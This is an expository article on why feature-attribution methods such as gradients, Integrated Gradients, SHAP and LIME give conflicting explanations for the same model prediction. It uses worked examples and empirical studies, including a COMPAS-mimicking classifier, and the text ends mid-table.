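# What to conclude when explanation methods disagree about the same AI prediction

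## How explanation methods work and why they can differ

A machine learning model takes a description of a case and returns an output. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return an estimated chance of default, while an image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for "cat". Researchers call the output a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, and they call the separate items in the description features. A feature is usually one column of a table in a loan file, a pixel or patch of pixels in an image, and a word or part of a word in a text.

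A large model computes its output from millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one applicant got a particular score. Explanation methods are meant to recover the reason. Many of them produce an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check that list against medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

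Several such methods are in wide use, and on the same prediction they often give different scores, different rankings and sometimes opposite signs. Even then, more than one of them can often be right, because the question "how much did this feature contribute?" is imprecise, and the methods' formulas define "contribute" in different ways.

### Five methods and their formulas

Let f be the model and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input whose prediction needs explaining. Most methods also need a baseline b, the reference input (or set of inputs) against which they measure a contribution. The baseline might be a blank picture for an image, or the average applicant for a loan application. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by pointing out that when people blame an event on a cause, they compare the event with what would have happened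 without that cause.

The simplest of the five methods is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They approximated the class score near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the gradients, then ranked pixels by the size of their weights, ignoring sign. One backward pass through the network computes the weights for all pixels. The gradient does not compare the image with a baseline, and it describes how the score responds only to very small changes in the image.

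Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the value of the feature:

score of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying each feature's value by its gradient extends a calculation used for linear models. If a credit score is 3 × income − 2 × debt, income contributes three times the applicant's income. In a nonlinear model, the gradient replaces the coefficient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this product implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros, since a feature's value xᵢ is its difference from zero.

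Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves from b to x. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i covers. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(b). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, usually between 20 and 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

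Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one after another. Each feature receives the change in output that occurs when its turn comes. That change usually depends on the order, so SHAP takes the average over every possible order:

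score of feature i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S stands for each set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the rest are absent. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. SHAP also satisfies completeness. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so for many models the software uses only a sample of them.

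The fifth method is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching random features off, which for a text means deleting words and for an image means greying out patches. It then runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear model g to the results. Write z for a copy, with zᵢ = 1 if feature i is still on and 0 if it is off. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

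Σ over z of π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

and wᵢ is the score of feature i. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives copies close to the original more influence. D is the distance between copy and original, and the width σ sets how quickly the influence fades. The term Ω keeps the explanation short by limiting how many features may have a weight. Nothing in the procedure forces the weights to satisfy completeness.

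Other methods use the network's internal values. Attention rollout, for example, traces the attention weights that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses to pass information between parts of its input. Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value from another run and measures how the output changes.

### A worked example

A function of two features is enough to separate the methods. Take

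f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

with input (1, 0.5) and baseline (0, 0). One can picture two sources of evidence and a score that cannot rise above 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind, whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1, to show where gradients fail. All the calculations below need only four values:

f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, f(1, 0.5) = min(1, 1.5) = 1

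The features sum to 1.5 at this input, well past the point where the function becomes flat. Changing x₁ to 0.99 or 1.01 leaves the output at 1, and so does a small change in x₂. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and so is the gradient multiplied by the input.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, so x₁ scores 0.5. Removing x₂ leaves the output at f(1, 0) = 1, so x₂ scores 0. Another method adds one feature at a time to the baseline. Adding x₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding x₂ alone raises it from 0 to 0.5, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.5.

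SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it receives 1 − 0 = 1 and x₂ receives 1 − 1 = 0. If x₂ comes first, it receives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and x₁ receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The averages are (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for x₁ and (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 for x₂.

Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along the path (α, 0.5α), where the features sum to 1.5α. Both gradients are 1 until that sum reaches 1, at α = 2/3, and 0 after that, so each averages 2/3. Multiplying each average by how far its feature moves, 1 or 0.5, gives about 0.67 and 0.33.

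LIME's answer depends on the choice of σ. With two features, only four on/off copies exist, and their outputs are the four values above. If all four count equally and Ω is ignored, the weight of x₁ is the mean output with x₁ on minus the mean output with x₁ off, (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the same calculation gives 0.25 for x₂. These weights match SHAP's, but only because there are two features. If D² is the number of features switched off and σ = 1, each copy with one feature off has a weight of 0.37 in the fit, the copy with both off has 0.14, and the original has 1. The feature weights are then about (0.63, 0.13). As σ approaches zero, the copy with both features off has less and less influence on the fit, and the feature weights approach (0.5, 0), the same as occlusion.

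| Method | What the scores measure | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a tiny change at the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | the same rate, scaled by the feature's value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one feature | loss when the other feature stays | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adding one feature | gain when the other feature is absent | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP | average gain over both orders | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
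| Integrated Gradients | gain while both features grow together | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | slopes of the best linear fit to nearby copies | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, and anyone can check each pair of numbers against its definition. Mistakes arise when readers take a row to measure something else. The zeros in the first row correctly show that tiny changes to the features don't affect the output, but they would badly mislead a reader who took them to mean that the features played no part in the output of 1.

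Nearly all the variation arises because the two features overlap. Alone, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 0.5, but together they contribute only 1, so 0.5 of their separate effects is redundant. Occlusion subtracts this 0.5 from both features, adding one feature at a time subtracts it from neither, and SHAP subtracts half of it from each. Integrated Gradients increases both features in proportion until they reach the ceiling, so it divides the total in the ratio of their values, two to one. Without the ceiling, f would be x₁ + x₂, and every row would be (1, 0.5) except the plain gradient, which would be (1, 1).

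Gradient times input can miss a feature's effect even where the function is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 with baseline 0. The feature raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at the input is 0.034, so gradient times input attributes only 0.034 to the feature. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993.

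### The choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution of this kind depends on a few choices, and that a score means little until the analyst states them. The small function shows how much each choice can matter.

Methods can differ in how they treat an absent feature. They can replace its value with one from the baseline, ignoring the other features, or compute the expected output given only the features that remain. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but then assume that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the first. The two approaches agree when features are independent and can differ when they are not. Suppose the data contain only two kinds of case, (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), equally often. The average output is 0.5, and the output for (1, 0.5) is 0.5 higher. SHAP divides this difference between the two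 features. If it fills in absent features with values drawn at random from the data, the scores are (0.375, 0.125). If it conditions on the known features, x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 0.5 and vice versa, so either feature alone determines the prediction and the scores are (0.25, 0.25).

Specialists disagree about whether conditioning or overwriting is better. Sarpong and Commey report that some object to conditioning because it can credit a feature for what it reveals about other features, and others object to overwriting because it runs the model on combinations that never occur. In the example above, (0, 0.5) is such a combination.

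The baseline affects the scores just as much, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gave (0.67, 0.33). With baseline (0, 0.5), only x₁ changes along the path, and the result is (0.5, 0). With baseline (0.5, 0.5), the output is already 1 at the start, so there is no change in output to divide between the features, and both score 0. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁x₂ at input (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from baseline (1, 0).

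Even when the baseline and input are fixed, the path between them affects how credit is divided between the features. In the worked example, a path that raises x₁ fully before x₂ gives (1, 0), and one that raises x₂ first gives (0.5, 0.5). SHAP averages these two results, while Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a clearer example, min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is always the smaller value along the straight line and so determines the output. SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2), because neither feature raises the output until the other is present. Even though they invented Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

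For LIME the corresponding choice is the neighbourhood, which is set by which altered copies to sample and how much weight to give the distant ones. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this idea to other methods. It shows that eight methods, including all five described here, fit a simple linear model to the original one and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. It also proves that no explanation is good everywhere. However well a simple model fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the gap between the original model and the best simple model available. If the original model is itself linear, this gap is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error.

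Finally, explanations can differ because they explain different outputs of the same model. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" fell, so Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class. The output can also be a yes/no decision. If a bank approves an applicant whenever f is at least 0.8, the four values become 0, 1, 0 and 1, and SHAP gives (1, 0) for the decision, where it gave (0.75, 0.25) for the same applicant's score.

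Some researchers have tried to settle these choices by listing properties that any sound attribution must have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states two common ones. A feature with no effect on the function should score zero, and two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attribution even if they are built differently. Such requirements rule out some methods but leave more than one. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable, once the meaning of a feature's absence is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method built on a single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Both theorems are correct, but each considers a different set of candidate methods, so the two methods can still give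 different scores, as with (0.75, 0.25) and (0.67, 0.33).

### Three kinds of conflict

When two attributions of one prediction differ, there are three possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

The methods may measure different quantities. In the worked example, the gradient and SHAP differ because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP describes a feature's share of the whole. More computing will not make them agree, so the remedy is to decide which quantity the user needs. Practitioners seem to know that the raw scores measure different things. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 24 of 25 data scientists said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, though they still expected the methods to agree on which features matter most.

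Methods can also differ because one of them estimates its own quantity badly, which is an actual error. If a program approximates Integrated Gradients with ten steps, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it finds a gradient of 1 at six of them and reports (0.6, 0.3). These scores should sum to 1 but sum to 0.9, which reveals the error. With a single step at the end of the path, the program returns (0, 0), which is the same as gradient times input. Checking completeness doesn't catch this kind of error in SHAP, because a program that samples only one order reports (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), and both sum to 1. Only a second run with other random orders, or a much larger sample, would reveal it.

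LIME also relies on sampling, using altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the input get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats the sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A user can check how much sampling affects the explanation of a given prediction by running LIME several times and comparing the lists.

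Finally, explanations can differ because teams run the same method with different settings. Two teams may both use Integrated Gradients, one with a black image as the baseline and the other with a blurred image. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, cites an earlier finding that occlusion, which covers parts of a picture with a grey square, can highlight a different area when the size of the square changes. A new baseline also defines a new quantity, so this kind of conflict overlaps with the first. In practice, though, teams can agree on a setting and rerun the method, whereas in general no setting turns SHAP into a gradient.

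Sarpong and Commey turn these distinctions into a procedure. An analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares the baselines and the treatment of absent features. Next, the analyst measures each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. The analyst should report that the methods disagree in substance only if a difference remains after these checks.

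Disagreement between methods that make different choices can be evidence about the model, so their further claim that it reflects only those choices is a little too strong. With the same single baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would have agreed on x₁ + x₂, and they disagreed only because of the ceiling at 1. Their disagreement is evidence that the model does not simply add up its features, though it does not show which attribution to use.

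### Faithfulness and plausibility

How well an attribution accounts for the model depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that the model never used. They consider this possibly the worst case, worse than an explanation that looks odd and makes the judge suspicious.

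Asking people which of two attributions looks better therefore cannot settle a conflict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its output, so their verdict measures plausibility. Showing that an explanation helps its users is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when they see highlighted words and distrust it when they see highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

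Testing faithfulness is harder because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Two common proxies use the features that an attribution ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the tester deletes those features, and sufficiency is how close the score stays to its original value when the tester keeps only those features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also show that each can conflict with a third test, which compares predicted with actual changes in the score.

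The worked example contains the same kind of conflict. Suppose we remove one feature at a time and compare the drop in output with that feature's score. The drops are 0.5 and 0, so the occlusion scores (0.5, 0) match exactly and the SHAP scores (0.75, 0.25) are each off by 0.25. Now suppose we remove both features at once and compare the drop, which is 1, with the sum of the scores. The SHAP scores match because they sum to 1, but the occlusion scores sum to only 0.5.

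Shanklin and colleagues consider three sources of such conflicts between tests: different ideas of what faithfulness is, different specifications of the same idea, and errors in measuring an agreed quantity. They attribute most of the disagreement to the second. Whether a list of scores is accurate depends on what it is taken to claim, and the list alone doesn't settle that. A user might read it as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that suffice for the result. On this view, the tester has to establish how the explanation will be used before choosing a test. Their argument covers attributions and selected sets of features, and they leave open whether it extends to other forms of explanation.

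Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so someone can always find an input on which it is wrong. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input, rather than ask whether it is faithful. For example, the pair (0.5, 0) exactly predicts how the output changes after removing either feature alone from the input (1, 0.5), but it accounts for only half of the change after removing both.

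## A recidivism classifier explained by six methods

COMPAS is a commercial program that judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce its ratings of high or low risk, and the network matched them for 84% of the defendants in the test data. The network used seven facts about each defendant: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The researchers then explained the network's predictions with six methods and compared the results. These explanations describe the network, not COMPAS itself or why people reoffend.

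The team first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States to find out what they counted as a disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. Most said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score for a loan.

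### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods score four features of one defendant as follows, with each feature's rank by absolute value in brackets.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.4 (1) | +0.5 (1) |
| Prior crimes | +0.3 (2) | +0.1 (4) |
| Length of stay | +0.2 (3) | +0.3 (2) |
| Sex | +0.1 (4) | +0.2 (3) |

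Four of the measures use only the top k features of each list. With k = 3, method A's top features are age, prior crimes and length of stay, and method B's are age, length of stay and sex. Rank agreement is the share of the k places that hold the same feature in both lists. Only age is in the same place in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

Rank correlation uses the whole list. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and for n features without ties it equals

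1 − 6 Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, −2, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top k with the same rank in both | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
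| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | correlation between the two sets of ranks | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two lists score anywhere from 0 to 0.67 depending on the measure, so an agreement figure means little unless the measure is named. It also helps to know what score chance alone would produce. Krishna and colleagues set k = 5 for the COMPAS network, and any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random lists would average 0.71 on feature agreement, 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures on COMPAS, probably partly because even random lists score high on them.

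### How often the methods disagreed

The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs), the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. In the 2022 version of the paper, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For those defendants, one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low.

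Sampling error cannot explain much of the disagreement. Seven features have only 128 possible subsets, so the team ran KernelSHAP on all of them and got exact values. For the other sampling-based methods, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores.

Across all the COMPAS models to which gradient methods apply, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each pair disagreed strongly with the other. The formulas help explain this split, because only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply a rate of change by the feature's distance from its baseline. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 per year of age and by 0.5 for a felony charge. The charge has the larger gradient, but for a defendant aged 50, age contributes 1.0 against a baseline of zero and the charge contributes 0.5. It is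 correct to rank the charge first by gradient and age first by contribution.

A second dataset, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The methods disagreed more on it than on COMPAS. The team suggested that more features leave more room for the methods to rank them differently. However, when they later compared four datasets with 7 to 128 features, they saw no drastic change in disagreement.

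For text, they used a network that sorts news items into four topics, and set k = 11, about a quarter of the words in an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average the two lists had the same word in about one of the eleven places, or fewer. Rank agreement is a strict measure, because moving every word in a list down one place reduces its agreement with the original list to zero. Feature agreement is less strict, and by that measure the gradient and gradient times input reached 0.61.

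On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, far higher than on text, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001. But LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a few large patches, and the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Since both the methods and the units differed, we can't tell from this comparison which caused the gap in agreement. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely one divides the image.

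These figures don't show that any method was wrong. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) found similarly low agreement on text models and concluded that this shows only that the methods are not interchangeable.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to choose between explanations. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for defendants whom the COMPAS network had correctly rated high-risk. In 68% of the answers, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. These were mild cases. According to an appendix to the journal version (2024), the team picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best.

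Participants relied on KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, but on gradient times input in only 7.0% of its conflicts. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned a method's general standing, such as its theory or how recently its paper came out. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that the participant habitually used LIME or SHAP for tables. In 38% of conflicts, participants answered "it depends".

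Participants handled such conflicts similarly in their own work. Of the 14 who had met them there, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

Theory is a weak reason to prefer SHAP here, because Integrated Gradients has a uniqueness theorem too, and neither theorem determines what a user needs to know. Intuition is a worse guide, because it measures only how plausible an explanation seems. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. If the network did rely on race, a user who preferred the more natural-looking explanation would discard the evidence of it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) warns that people can also exploit disagreement deliberately, by presenting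 an explanation in which a protected attribute looks unimportant even though it determined the prediction.

One participant who answered "it depends" gave a better reason, saying that the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare the defendant with some baseline or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. That question concerns the purpose of the explanation, and one can answer it using the formulas.

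### Averaging the explanations

Other researchers have tried to remove the need to choose. The simplest proposal is to average the scores, which Rieger and Hansen suggested in 2019. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, proved what averaging can guarantee. Let Q be a measure of an explanation's squared error on some test, so that lower is better. Then

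Q(average) = average of the Qs − spread of the explanations around their average

The spread is never negative, so the averaged explanation does at least as well as its members do on average. It can still do worse than the best member. In the previous section's worked example, occlusion's scores (0.5, 0) exactly matched the effect of removing one feature at a time, while SHAP's scores (0.75, 0.25) have a squared error of 0.125. The average of the two explanations, (0.625, 0.125), has an error of about 0.03, which is better than their mean error of 0.0625, but a user who wanted to know the effect of removing one feature would have done better with occlusion alone.

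Decker and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They altered parts of images and compared the change in output with the change the scores implied. On all five networks in this test, the plain average of seven methods had a larger error than the best single method. On DenseNet121, for example, the average had an error of 2.66, compared with 2.60 for SmoothGrad.

Decker and colleagues propose choosing the weights of the average separately for each prediction, to minimise the error on 50 random alterations. On 200 new alterations, these weighted averages had a lower error than any individual method on all five networks, with an error of 2.39 for DenseNet121. They also did better when the team altered the images in other ways. But the weights are best only for the test that the analyst chose, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that different explanations can do best on different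 tests of faithfulness. Decker and colleagues also acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over into the average.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. Training normally adjusts a network to minimise a loss, a number that measures its prediction errors. They add a reward for agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients:

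loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [ μ × s + (1 − μ) × p ]

Here s is the correlation between the two methods' ranks, and p is the correlation between their raw scores. λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ sets how the reward for agreement is split between ranks and scores. The second λ needs a minus sign in front of it so that minimising the loss raises the correlations, though the paper prints a plus sign. Ranks change abruptly when two scores swap order, which gives training no gradient, so the team replaced them with a smooth approximation.

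They tested this on three tables of data with λ = 0.5. On California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. The cost in accuracy, with μ = 0.75, was small on two of the tables:

| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement | Linear model |
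|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| California Housing | 84.9 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| Electricity | 81.3 | 80.1 | 73.3 |

On California Housing, however, the network lost about half its advantage over a linear model, which is much easier to explain. When the reward used only the raw scores (μ = 0), the network's accuracy there fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

Agreement between methods does not make them correct. In the earlier worked example, the gradient and gradient times input both gave (0, 0), although the two features had produced the whole output. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* treats strong disagreement as a warning signal but notes that methods in high agreement can still be wrong. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting disease in poultry, adds that steady background artefacts can produce high agreement and so look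 like robust evidence.

Schwarzschild and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested whether their training had merely made the explanations uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random noise, then counted how often a noise feature appeared among an explanation's top five. A random ranking would include at least one noise feature more than 98% of the time. For LIME on the Electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% with ordinary training to 9.1% with training for agreement. For SHAP on California Housing, it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, though most of the other rates fell or changed little. These results make it unlikely that the explanations had become meaningless, but they don't establish whether the real features were ranked correctly. A noise feature may even belong in the top five, because a network can learn to rely on noise during training.

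The networks trained for agreement also became closer to linear. But making networks more linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, hardly improved agreement. This is probably because the gradient and Integrated Gradients can differ even on an exactly linear model, as they did in the worked example without its ceiling.

A developer who hasn't chosen a model yet may find this trade worthwhile. It doesn't help a defendant whom an existing network has already rated, because retraining produces a different network, whose explanations don't apply to the old one's prediction. *GRANITE* (2026) proposes reducing disagreement without changing the model. It divides the possible inputs into regions where features interact less or depend less on one another, and explains the model within each region. In the worked example, the function is x₁ + x₂ wherever the features sum to less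 than 1, and most of the methods agree there. However, each explanation then compares a case with others in the same region, which may not be the comparison the user wanted.

### When equally accurate models have different explanations

The comparisons so far applied different explanation methods to the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) instead applied one method, SHAP, to five models trained on the same data. Four combined many decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which is a linear model. The study covered 24 datasets and compared pairs of models only on inputs for which all five made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common.

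For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high-risk, prior convictions had the most weight (38%) in XGBoost, a tree-based model, while age had the most (42%) in the logistic regression.

Even a swap between third and fourth place counts as a difference in the 76.8% figure. Under a stricter criterion, a rank correlation below 0.5, 35.4% of the comparisons differed. "Equally accurate" is approximate, since average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for the logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost.

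Thackshanaramana B attributes the conflicts mainly to the type of model, reasoning that trees can represent interactions between features that linear models cannot. Explanations of two tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. This explanation is plausible, but the study used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the software. With LIME, which treats all the models alike, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 on the five datasets tested. Thackshanaramana B says the gap is smaller because LIME's linear approximation hides some of the difference between models.

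In a further experiment, two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had explanations that correlated at 1.000. XGBoost uses no random sampling at its default settings, so the two runs probably produced the same model, which makes the result weaker evidence of consistency than it appears. Explanations from pairs of neural networks correlated below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, so explanations can also conflict between models of the same type.

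This problem differs from the one Krishna and colleagues studied. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and one model returns x₁ while another returns x₂. The models make identical predictions on every case. If SHAP replaces absent features with baseline values, it gives all the credit to x₁ in one model and all of it to x₂ in the other, and both explanations are exactly right. Better explanation methods could not remove the conflict, because the two explanations describe different functions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly faithful explanation accounts for only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

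Conflicting attributions also don't prove that two models work differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats low agreement as evidence of different grounds for a decision, but not as conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Averaging attributions across models is risky too. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which studies models that predict from gene activity, advises checking whether the explanations cluster around a single answer before summarising them as variation around it. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the average would divide the credit equally, which would describe neither model accurately.

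Thackshanaramana B proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction, and advises against reporting any single explanation as the official reason when the score is below 0.5. One COMPAS defendant's case scored 0.38. The advice suits an analyst who wants to use the models to learn which facts are linked to risk. A defendant who asks why a particular model rated them high-risk needs an explanation of that model, and a low score doesn't make that explanation false. It does show that another model of similar accuracy could have led to the same rating with a different stated reason.

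## Predicting what happens if an input is changed

People often read an attribution as advice. If income has a positive score, they expect a higher income to improve the result. Whether that is true depends on the method, and methods can differ even about the direction of the change. Take a model that returns

3x₁x₂² − 2x₁²x₂

at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, with baseline (0, 0). A user wants to know whether raising x₁ a little, with x₂ unchanged, would raise the output. SHAP gives x₁ a score of +0.5, because the output is 0 unless both features are present, so they share the 1 equally. Integrated Gradients gives −0.33, because the gradient for x₁ is −α² at each point (α, α) on the path. The plain gradient at the input is −1.

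Running the model at x₁ = 1.1 gives 0.88, so raising x₁ lowers the output. A user who took SHAP's positive sign to mean that raising x₁ would raise the output would be wrong, even though 0.5 is the correct SHAP value. Integrated Gradients has the right sign here, but only by luck. With x₂ fixed at 1, the model becomes 3x₁ − 2x₁², and Integrated Gradients has the wrong sign for that one-feature function too.

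### Different behaviour behind the same score

With baseline 0 and input 1 again, the outputs of f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x − 2x² both differ by 1 between baseline and input. Complete methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, assign that whole difference to the only feature, so they give it a score of 1 for both functions. But at the input, the slope of f is 1, while the slope of h is 3 − 4x = −1, because h peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls.

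Other functions separate the score from the behaviour in other ways:

| Function | Score from any complete method | Slope at x = 1 | Change in output from x = 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | −0.12 |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
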